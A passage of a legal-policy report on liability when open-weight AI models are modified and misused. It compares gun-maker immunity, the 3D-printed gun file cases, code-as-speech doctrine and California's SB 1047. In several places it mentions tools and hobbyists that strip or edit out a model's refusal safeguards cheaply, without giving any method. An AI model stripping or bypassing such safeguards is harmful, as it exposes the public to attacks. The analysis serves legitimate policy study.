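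Section 230 does not generally excuse a host from answering a subpoena for an uploader's identity, but it may limit what else a victim can demand. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and a lower court ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp, which had not been a party to the case, and three of the seven justices relied on section 230. Default judgments may therefore be less useful against hosts than Pfefferkorn's comments suggest.

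California has tried to put more pressure on intermediaries. The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US* reports that a 2025 law lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue third parties that facilitate them. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chiu demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and that Google remove five. Google suspended all five. Apple removed three and told the developers of four others to fix violations or risk removal. Both companies processed payments for apps, so they were more closely involved than a host that offers free weights. A host sued under the new law could argue that section 230 overrides it.

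Taking models down from hosts would make them harder to find but would not eliminate existing copies. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications depended more on how easy models were to install than on how many were uploaded. Action against the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies could therefore reduce casual use for a time, but other people could take over. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that he was trying to keep the tool available in case hosts took down altered models.

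### Regulating the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues consider whether regulation could reach modifiers more effectively than lawsuits. They focus on Britain and the European Union and recommend starting with voluntary guidance, under which modifiers would avoid changes likely to increase risk, update the model's documentation and report serious incidents. They also recommend that when governments regulate the original developers, they require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate modifiers directly only if monitoring showed that these measures were not enough.

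One possible rule for modifiers would apply only to models that were already regulated. It would cover anyone who knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had another reason to believe a modification could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with the authorities and explain what they had changed and why. They would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it.

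This would give honest businesses clearer instructions than negligence law does, and a regulator could act before anyone was hurt. But criminals would have no reason to register. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some modifiers might ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or thought enforcement unlikely. They also mention changing tort law so that courts would presume a modifier responsible unless the modifier proved otherwise. This could help a victim who had already found the right defendant, but it would not help victims find the defendant or collect damages.

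Guidance could have more influence on hobbyists who want to avoid causing harm. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who modify image models and share the results. Seventeen were hobbyists with full-time jobs, including hair design and physiotherapy, and two were freelancers. Twelve wanted platforms to ban models that could cause serious harm. Seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure their own models were safe.

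Several people who modify open models said they could not control their models after releasing them. One freelancer thought he was responsible for building a model safely and that users were responsible for what they did with it. Others worried that their models might have inherited problems from earlier ones. One tested other people's models before using them in her own work, but the creators had no official method for checking that a model was safe. Another said that "ethics are boring" and blamed the supply of sexually offensive models on audience demand.

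Kang and colleagues found that the norms of online communities influenced these creators more than formal policies did. A community can therefore encourage testing even when its members have too little money for lawsuits to deter them. The interviews are weaker evidence about people who modify models for crime, because people avoiding the police are unlikely to volunteer for a university study.

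## What does the immunity of gun makers show about liability for misuse?

A 2005 federal law makes American gun makers largely immune from lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. No such law protects developers that release AI weights. The gun cases still matter to these developers because they involve the same basic dispute, in which a business lawfully supplies something dangerous, a stranger uses it to commit a crime, and a victim who can't collect from the criminal sues the supplier.

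### The lawsuits before 2005

People who commit shootings are often poor, in prison or dead, so suing them seldom recovers much money. In the 1990s, victims and cities increasingly sued the gun industry instead. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes a 1998 suit by Chicago against 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors. The city claimed that the industry had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and that this had raised the costs of the city's police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans argued that manufacturers should have used technology that let only a gun's registered owner fire it.

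The industry won some of these cases without immunity. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because many other people stood between a maker and a shooting. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's suit in 2004. But the Ohio Supreme Court let a similar suit by Cincinnati go ahead in 2002. After a trial in 2003, a federal judge in New York found that the industry had created a public nuisance, but dismissed the case because the civil rights organisation that brought it had no right to sue.

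Gun makers and their supporters in Congress feared that losing a single large lawsuit could destroy the industry. Congress responded by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act.

### What the Act bars and what it allows

The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, protects licensed gun makers, importers and dealers, as well as ammunition sellers and trade associations. Nobody may bring a civil claim against them that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun or ammunition. The ban covers requests for court orders as well as damages, and it required courts to dismiss suits that were already under way. There are six exceptions:

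- **Criminal transfer:** a victim can sue someone whom a court has convicted of transferring a gun for use in a serious crime.
- **Negligent entrustment and negligence per se:** a victim can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it should have known was dangerous, or whose breach of a safety law counts as carelessness in itself.
- **Knowing violations:** a victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception.
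- **Contract and warranty:** a buyer can sue over broken promises about the gun.
- **Defects:** an injured person can sue over a defective design or a manufacturing fault, but not if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act.
- **Federal enforcement:** the US Attorney General can enforce federal gun laws.

Negligent entrustment depends on what the seller knew, or should have known, about a particular person. A dealer could be liable for selling a pistol to a customer who had just threatened to shoot his wife. The exception does not help a victim who can show only that the dealer knew some customers would commit crimes.

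The defect exception treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the only proximate cause of the injury, even if the shooting was foreseeable, so a victim cannot hold the defendant liable for the gun's design. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a foreseeable crime would not excuse the defendant.

Earlier versions of the bill would have allowed suits over recklessness or gross negligence, but Congress left that exception out. Even an extremely careless gun maker is therefore immune unless a victim's claim fits one of the six exceptions.

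### Sandy Hook and the marketing of a rifle

In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, victims' families sued the maker, distributor and seller of his Bushmaster rifle, which his mother had bought. They first claimed negligent entrustment, arguing that the companies should not have sold a military-style weapon to civilians. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected this claim because the families had not alleged that any company had reason to think its own direct customer would misuse the rifle.

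The families also claimed that the companies had broken Connecticut's unfair trade practices law by advertising the rifle for illegal violence. They said the gunman had dreamed of joining the army and had chosen this rifle because of its military image. The companies replied that the predicate exception covered only laws written specifically about guns. In 2019 the court disagreed, reading "applicable" to mean "capable of being applied" and noting that states had traditionally used consumer protection laws to police the marketing of dangerous products.

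Two federal appeals courts had read the exception more narrowly, holding in *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008) and *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) that general nuisance laws did not qualify. Claims based on specific gun laws have been more successful. In *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012), a New York court let an injured student sue a manufacturer, distributor and dealer after the dealer sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction. The student claimed that the defendants had knowingly violated the federal Gun Control Act.

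The Sandy Hook families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising helped cause the killings. Remington had gone bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020, and its insurers paid the settlement. Without insurance, the families might have collected very little even if they had won in court.

### Mexico's suit against American manufacturers

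In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American manufacturers, claiming that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold guns to traffickers for drug cartels. Because the Act barred an ordinary negligence claim, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales and so had knowingly broken the law themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). To aid and abet a crime, a company must actively help it happen and intend it to succeed. A merchant does not meet this test merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

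The Court contrasted two of its earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 5,000 morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 weaker ones a year. The pharmacy also gave him special discounts and ignored official warnings, so the Court held that it could be convicted of assisting his illegal drug sales. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that failing to remove a terrorist group's posts did not make social media companies liable for the group's attack.

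The Court thought the gun makers had behaved more like the social media companies. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers, and the gun makers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers. It also did not matter that the guns had serial numbers that criminals could remove.

A developer that releases weights could use much of this reasoning, because it offers the model to everyone on the same terms, does not know which users will commit crimes, and has not found safeguards that users cannot remove. But Mexico had to show deliberate help only because the Act barred its negligence claims. The family of the patient who died in the hospital attack could sue for negligence without showing that the developer wanted the attack to succeed.

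Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result for a different reason. She wrote that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). However, some states had already begun to prohibit these practices.

### New York's law and the failed appeal

A 2021 New York law requires companies selling guns in the state to use "reasonable controls and procedures" against illegal sales and misuse. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Cert. Denial In NSSF v. James*, the law also forbids them from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable sales and marketing. The state's attorney general, local governments and injured people can sue. Because the law is specifically about selling and marketing guns, a knowing violation can fit the predicate exception,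 so the law restores something close to a negligence claim.

The industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), sued to block the law, arguing that the federal Act overrode it. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law in July 2025 in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James*. The NSSF had challenged the whole law before the state enforced it, so it had to show that the law could never validly apply, which it failed to do. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law* (2026) reports that one judge, Dennis Jacobs, agreed with the result but complained that "a mob of public and private actors" could enforce it.

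On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the NSSF's appeal. This leaves New York's law in force without establishing that it is valid, and a company can still claim immunity in a particular case. New York told the Court that at least nine states had passed laws to fit the exception, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*.

Plaintiffs have started to use these laws. New York's attorney general sued companies that allegedly sold tens of thousands of unfinished parts, which buyers turned into untraceable "ghost guns". One company advertised its products as "UNSERIALIZED UNREGISTERED UNTRACEABLE". Survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo have also sued under New York's law, according to Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*.

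A New Jersey case is closer to the problem of modified AI models. The Western Journal's *Supreme Court Allows Gun Ruling Favoring Letitia James to Stand* reports that the state sued Glock in December 2024 because people can easily convert its pistols to fire like machine guns. If New Jersey won, plaintiffs could cite the case against an AI developer whose safeguards were easy to remove. The developer would argue that the ruling depended on a statute about guns.

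Congress could still stop these suits. A June 2026 discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would change the federal Act's definitions and require courts to dismiss pending cases covered by its immunity.

### Should suppliers of lawful products be immune?

Supporters of immunity say that the person who commits a crime should be held responsible for it. The NSSF compares suing gun makers to making Anheuser-Busch and Ford pay for drunk driving. But most American states let victims of drunk drivers sue a bar that served an obviously drunk customer. These laws hold the bar liable because it could see the danger, and they do not make the brewer liable. The gun Act's exception for negligent entrustment works similarly.

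Supporters also argue that open-ended liability could end a lawful trade, since even a careful company might go bankrupt defending itself against many cities at once. Opponents replied in 2005 that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry, and that nobody could check the industry's legal costs because most gun companies were privately owned. But the number of suits is weak evidence about the risk of bankruptcy, because a single city could claim the cost of years of policing.

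Critics of immunity argue that it removes the pressure on manufacturers to distribute guns carefully. Suppose a manufacturer earns $200,000 a year from a shop whose illegal sales cause $1 million of harm. If victims could sue for negligence, the manufacturer would have a reason to stop supplying the shop. With immunity, it would lose $200,000 by cutting off the shop and save nothing in damages, unless its conduct fitted an exception. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected during the debate that the bill rewrote a traditional rule, under which companies can be liable for their own negligence even when someone else is liable too.

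There is little evidence about which side was right. The Congressional Research Service cites one study of the Act's effects, by Mark Gius (2024), which found that the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had minimal effect on sales of rifles and other long guns. Supporters could say that immunity kept lawful businesses alive, and critics that it let them ignore the harm their products caused. Researchers cannot test the critics' claim with sales figures. They would need to know whether manufacturers supervised their dealers less carefully after 2005.

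### How the comparison applies to open weights

A developer might cite the Act as evidence that Congress thinks suppliers should not pay for strangers' crimes. A plaintiff could reply that Congress had to pass a special law to protect gun makers and has not passed one for those who release AI weights. Neither argument would settle an AI case, because the Act does not apply and courts had reached conflicting results before it was passed.

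*Hamilton* may be more useful to a developer than the Act, because New York's highest court decided it under ordinary negligence law. But the court relied partly on the long chain of people between a gun maker and a shooting. By contrast, an attacker can download weights that the developer uploaded, with only a host between them.

Guns also reach the public differently from published model weights. Federal law requires gun dealers to hold licences, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records of sales. A gun maker can say that it relies on these checks, and it can stop supplying a dealer who ignores them. A developer that publishes weights has no licensed dealers to rely on or cut off. Gun makers also have to manufacture every gun, so they can reduce the supply if they learn of a danger, but other people can keep copying published weights for almost nothing.

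A model has many more lawful uses than a gun, so the public would lose more if liability kept a model private than if it took one type of gun off the market. But one model can help many attackers at once. A developer might also claim free-speech protection for publishing its model's files, which a company selling finished guns could not easily do.

Some lawmakers want to protect AI developers by statute, and copying the gun Act's exceptions would favour open release. Suppose a closed developer saw a customer planning to attack a hospital and did not close the account. The victims might have a claim for negligent entrustment. They would have no such claim against a developer that had published the same model, because it would never have learned who the attacker was. The exception for knowing violations would help the victims only if legislators had also passed rules about releasing models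 and the developer had knowingly broken one.

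## What do the cases on 3D-printed gun files show about publishing dangerous files?

Since 2013, American governments have tried to stop people from publishing computer files for making guns at home. These publishers are a closer comparison to developers of open-weight models than gun makers are, because both the publishers and the developers give away files that anyone can copy. Legal threats have repeatedly made one well-known publisher take down its files or restrict access to them, but copies have stayed online and other groups have published better designs. Courts have started to decide whether such files count as speech. If the files do, the Constitution limits both government bans and victims' lawsuits.

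### The Liberator and the State Department

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes gun rights, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Anyone with a 3D printer could use them to make a gun with no serial number. The organisation said users downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times" within days, according to Small Arms Defense Journal's *Defense Distributed*.

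On May 8, 2013, the State Department warned Defense Distributed that it might have broken the rules on exporting weapons information. The department treated posting a file online as an export because foreigners could download it. It told the organisation to remove the files while officials decided which ones the rules covered, and Defense Distributed complied. Lawfare reports that the department eventually concluded the rules covered six of the original files.

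Defense Distributed sued in 2015, partly on free-speech grounds, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to let it publish while the case continued. A trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the refusal two to one. The majority weighed the possible harm on each side without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that Defense Distributed could still publish later if it won, but that files published before a loss "would remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have gun, will enjoin*, 2016).

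*The Right to Share Arms?* objects that the Liberator files were already freely available elsewhere. This weakens the case for suppressing them, but Defense Distributed also wanted to publish new files. The majority's argument is strongest for a file that nobody has published yet, so it would better support blocking the first release of a dangerous model than ordering a developer to take down one that has already been released.

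The Supreme Court declined to hear Defense Distributed's case against the State Department (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed weapons threatened national security and world peace, but later that month it agreed to settle. The State Department promised to temporarily change its list of controlled weapons and to send a letter authorising publication, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019).

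### The move to the Commerce Department

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to block the settlement. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change in 2018 and struck it down in 2019. In January 2020 the government tried again, with formal rules that moved control of most ordinary guns and the files for making them from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and another injunction kept the gun files under the State Department.

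The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that injunction in April 2021 by a vote of two to one. Judge Ryan Nelson (2021) wrote the majority opinion in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*. Courthouse News reported that the majority thought courts had no power to review the rule changes. Midpage (2021) quotes the statutes behind this view, including one under which the designation of weapons for export control "shall not be subject to judicial review". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, then announced that it had taken over regulation of the files. Six years after Defense Distributed first sued, neither appeals court had decided whether the files were speech.

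The states had argued that Commerce Department control "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, an article by the gun-control group Everytown. But the department's rules still require a licence to post files online if they are ready to put into a machine that will make a gun or its main part. The rules do not cover a drawing that needs more preparation.

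A similar rule for model weights would depend on how much work a user must do before the model runs. Weights need separate software to run, but that software is free and easy to install, so needing it would be a poor reason to exempt them.

### New Jersey's ban

Judge Cheryl Krause's (2026) opinion for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* describes how New Jersey used state law to try to stop the publication of gun files. In July 2018 the state's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents, claiming that this violated the state's public nuisance and negligence laws. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. The state's demand therefore changed the company's conduct before any court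 had decided whether publishing the files was negligent.

That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The law covers files given away as well as those sold. By contrast, a developer that gives away weights without a commercial motive could probably avoid products liability.

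Defense Distributed resumed publishing gun files online in 2020, but it now screens visitors. It refuses to send them to people outside the United States, or to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

Defense Distributed also challenged New Jersey's actions in court, and judges in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about which state should hear the case. In 2023 a New Jersey judge dismissed the case but invited Defense Distributed to explain more fully what its files expressed. Defense Distributed declined, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on February 12, 2026.

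### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech, and in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that it also limits the damages a court can award for a publication in a private lawsuit. If weights were speech, the developer in the hospital case could use the First Amendment to defend itself against the patient's family.

American judges first considered whether computer code is speech when the government restricted the export of encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting a licence. He had written it in source code, which people can read and another program translates into object code for the computer. The Ninth Circuit held that the source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to explain and test their ideas,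 but expressed no view on object code. The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, so *Bernstein* is no longer binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code makes a computer do something. The government could still regulate it if the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a restriction serve an important public interest without limiting much more speech than necessary.

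*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both its source code and its object code were speech because they could convey information to programmers, but still upheld a federal ban on distributing it. The ban applied because of what the program made a computer do, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

The Third Circuit went further than *Junger* in requiring publishers to prove expression. Krause wrote that a publisher must show that the particular use of code that a law restricts communicates ideas in a way that the First Amendment covers. Code that only performs a function gets no coverage. To decide, a court should consider:

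- the technical form of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who communicates through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or do both
- what, if anything, it communicates

Code does not meet this test merely because someone could learn from it. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one.

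The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint listed many types of file, including ordinary text about gun laws, but did not make clear which ones New Jersey had banned or what ideas those files expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the decision improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection, but only if judges found their code expressive enough.

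Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. It argues that a court should consider what code does only after accepting that the First Amendment applies, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger*. The order matters because *Junger* requires the government to give a good reason for restricting the code, while under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher that cannot show that its code is expressive loses before the government has to give any reason.

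Defense Distributed also says its files store information and do nothing until someone adds software, equipment, materials and judgment. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that in September the Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on November 25. The Court has not yet announced whether it will hear the case.

### Are model weights speech?

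Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argued in a 2024 essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The encryption decisions protected source code because programmers use it to share ideas. But people cannot read billions of weights that way, and most people who download them want to run the model. On this view, weights are more like object code than like the source code in those decisions.

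A developer could reply that *Corley* covered object code too, and that researchers study weights to learn how a model works. This reply is stronger for a developer that publishes weights alongside a research paper than for a company that simply wants people to use its model, because the Third Circuit looks at how the code is actually used.

The developer might also claim that it expresses its judgment through the weights, since it chose the training data and trained the model to answer in certain ways. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies can express themselves by choosing which posts to show. However, a model's ability to find software flaws is very different from an editorial opinion.

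Another argument relies on users' rights. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information and use it in their own speech. Courts have not settled this. In *Garcia*, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if the output were protected, a developer would not necessarily have the right to publish the weights, since it could supply the same text through its own service.

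Rozenshtein's position looks stronger under the Third Circuit's test, at least for a law that restricts weights because they can carry out cyberattacks. A court could uphold such a law even if it treated the weights as speech, since the Second Circuit treated code as speech in *Corley* and still upheld a restriction on it. A law that banned a model because of the political opinions it produced would be much harder to defend.

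The First Amendment might also protect a developer less in a lawsuit if judges see weights as a tool. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about edible mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher because the book contained ideas. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. The Third Circuit relied on this comparison, and Krause added that the First Amendment does not give manufacturers absolute protection from tort claims when their products run on defective code. That remark was not necessary to the decision and concerned defects rather than crimes, so it would help the family in the hospital case only a little.

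Courts have sometimes let victims sue over dangerous information even when it appeared in a book. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a hired killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and the Fourth Circuit let his victims' relatives sue the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, a concession that a developer of a general-purpose model would never make.

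### Making publishers liable by statute

A legislature can avoid many of the difficulties of a negligence claim by making publication itself illegal. Since 2023, California has prohibited people from distributing code for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. Since January 1, 2026, it has also prohibited knowingly, wilfully or recklessly helping or promoting the unlawful manufacture of guns. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is much easier to prove than intent to assist a crime, which Mexico had to show in its case against American gun makers. A similar AI law could make a developer liable for publishing a model after its own tests revealed a serious danger, even if the developer hoped that nobody would misuse the model.

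In February 2026, the California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) announced a suit against two Florida companies, the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, and three individuals. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, their websites linked to free files for more than 150 designs of guns and illegal accessories. The files were on Odysee, a video and file-sharing site, which the state did not sue. The state alleges that the download pages did not check whether visitors were in California or had a licence.

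State investigators downloaded one design and printed the frame of a pistol in about 7.5 hours. An agent then followed the instructions and assembled a working gun with widely sold parts, which took another hour. This experiment helps the state, which has to prove that the companies distributed code that can make a gun. Unlike a victim suing for negligence, the state does not have to trace a particular shooting to a particular download. But it is asking for penalties and a court order, not compensation for anyone who was shot.

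The defendants dispute California's account. Matthew Larosiere, one of the individual defendants, told American Rifleman that Gatalog is just a group of hobbyists who found each other (*California is Going After Out-Of-State Home Gunsmiths*, 2026). The state alleges that Gatalog's leaders approve each design after others have tested it. If the state can prove this, it will be easier to hold the leaders responsible for what the site publishes. CTRLPew, its manager and several others have also sued the California officials in federal court in Orlando. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) presents the dispute as a civil-rights case.

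Defendants who publish gun files probably cannot rely on the 2005 immunity law for gun makers, though no court appears to have settled this. The law covers licensed businesses, and only for harm done with guns, ammunition or their parts. A computer file is not a gun, ammunition or a part of either, and many publishers have no licence.

A publisher that also sold gun parts would have a better argument for immunity, and California alleges that the Gatalog defendants sell parts kits. But the state could argue that they knowingly broke a law about gun sales or marketing, which is one of the exceptions to immunity. A court would then have to decide whether giving away a file counts as selling or marketing a gun.

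### How far the files spread and whether they caused harm

Legal pressure led Defense Distributed, whose name and address the authorities knew, to remove its files in 2013 and again in 2018, switch to mailing them, and later begin screening visitors. But the State Department's letter arrived only after the first downloads, and Defense Distributed now claims its files have been downloaded millions of times. That figure does not show how many people printed guns, since many may have kept the files out of curiosity or as a protest.

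Other people also began publishing gun files. Gatalog's predecessor, Deterrence Dispensed, started in 2019, the year after New Jersey passed its ban. According to California, Gatalog now offers files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun designed for people with little knowledge of gunsmithing, along with a 110-page guide. The FGC-9 is a far more useful weapon than the Liberator. A ban on one publisher may therefore delay that publisher's new designs without stopping the technology from improving.

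An established publisher can make files more dangerous even if copies are available elsewhere. Gatalog promises designs that independent testers have verified, along with recommended printer settings and assembly instructions. Someone who had to choose among untested copies on anonymous websites would be more likely to get a gun that did not work. Shutting down a trusted source could therefore prevent some harm, although California has not shown how much.

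Some evidence connects the files to crimes, but it is limited. The most prominent example is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. California alleges that the killer used a homemade gun based on a design that Deterrence Dispensed first released. The state also cites the arrest of a 14-year-old in Santa Rosa for allegedly making guns with a 3D printer.

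California's larger statewide totals are a weaker measure of printed guns, because they include many ghost guns made the traditional way, from unfinished parts and kits. Police in the state recovered 26 ghost guns in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 ghost guns and machine-gun conversion devices a year between 2021 and 2025. San Francisco's police recovered about 40 guns with printed components between 2022 and 2025, or roughly ten a year.

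The figures also don't show how many of these crimes would not have happened without the files. Some of the criminals could have bought a stolen gun or assembled one from a kit. A file would make more difference to a child, or to someone with a criminal record who had no other source. People harmed by an attacker using an open-weight model would have the same difficulty showing that the attacker could not have used another tool.

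### Where model weights differ

Replacing a withheld AI model is much harder than replacing a gun design. A few hobbyists can design a gun, and California says printers suitable for making one start at about $200. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the largest AI training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the few companies that can afford such runs kept their weights private, hobbyists could not train an equivalent model.

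Companies that publish model weights to attract customers may also be easier to deter than Defense Distributed, which exists to promote gun rights and has fought governments in court for more than a decade. These companies have less reason to continue if the expected damages exceed the commercial benefit. They also have assets that a court can reach, at least if they do business in the United States.

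These differences matter most before the first release. Afterwards, people can copy weights as easily as gun files, and hobbyists can modify them cheaply. Using weights takes even less effort than using gun files, because nobody has to print or assemble parts. A statute that applied only to people who modify models would therefore have the same problem as the gun laws, with new publishers replacing those who stop.

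Dangerous weights would also be harder to define in a statute than gun files. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's ban was too vague because it applied to files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. The Third Circuit disagreed, since the ban covered only a narrow category of digital files with a specific function. That wording would not work for AI, because a ban on weights that "may be used" in a cyberattack could cover almost any model that writes good software. Legislators would need to specify how dangerous a model must be and how to test for that.

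## How do statutes and bills treat open-weight releases?

No American statute specifies who is liable when someone modifies an open model and the modified copy causes harm, so victims must mostly rely on ordinary negligence law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have kept the original developer responsible for nearly every modified copy, but the governor vetoed it. Several bills in Congress would divide responsibility in other ways, and one would make developers immune from some claims. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They can make a company that releases or modifies a model commercially pay for injuries even if it was careful.

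### SB 1047 and the $10 million line

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before publishing such a model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that ordinary people could easily find elsewhere.

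These duties also covered derivatives of the model, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and many retrained copies. When testing, the developer had to consider what people might do by modifying the model. Someone who retrained it became a developer with their own duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary of the bill by the blogger thezvi.

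Read literally, however, the bill treated a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That would have excluded the cheap retraining most people do. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because it would have made the developer responsible for unmodified copies and expensive modifications but not for anything in between. Some cheap changes would have counted anyway, since the bill separately covered modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning". A tool that removes a model's refusals by editing the weights without further training arguably makes that kind of change.

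On the usual reading, almost everyone who removes safeguards would have stayed below the bill's cost threshold, because removing them costs so little. The bill therefore placed responsibility on the original developer, which could have withheld the weights and could afford to pay.

Only the state's attorney general could have sued under the bill, though victims would have kept their ordinary claims. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, the court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later breach. It could also have awarded damages. The harm would not have had to be a critical harm, since one death caused by a breach would have been enough. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users, so an indemnity like the one in Meta's Llama licence would not have protected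 the developer.

### Why open-source advocates objected

The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the text that the legislature passed applied this duty only to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that the shutdown requirement would make programmers hesitate to build on models that might disappear.

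The duty to prevent harm from derivatives was a more serious problem, because it had no such limit. Nobel and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the developer of an open frontier model could not have met the bill's duties, because the bill required reasonable care, not success in preventing harm. A developer that tested its model against hostile retraining and found little danger could have argued that it had complied. But the bill directed courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", and most of those developers keep their models closed. An open developer might therefore have looked careless compared with companies that could monitor their users.

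Ben Brooks objects more broadly in AI Frontiers that laws exempting cheaper models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, because an open developer whose models improve will eventually cross the threshold and face uncertain liability for other people's modifications. The exemptions also apply to some capable models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but it is so far below $100 million that the bill would probably not have covered the model.

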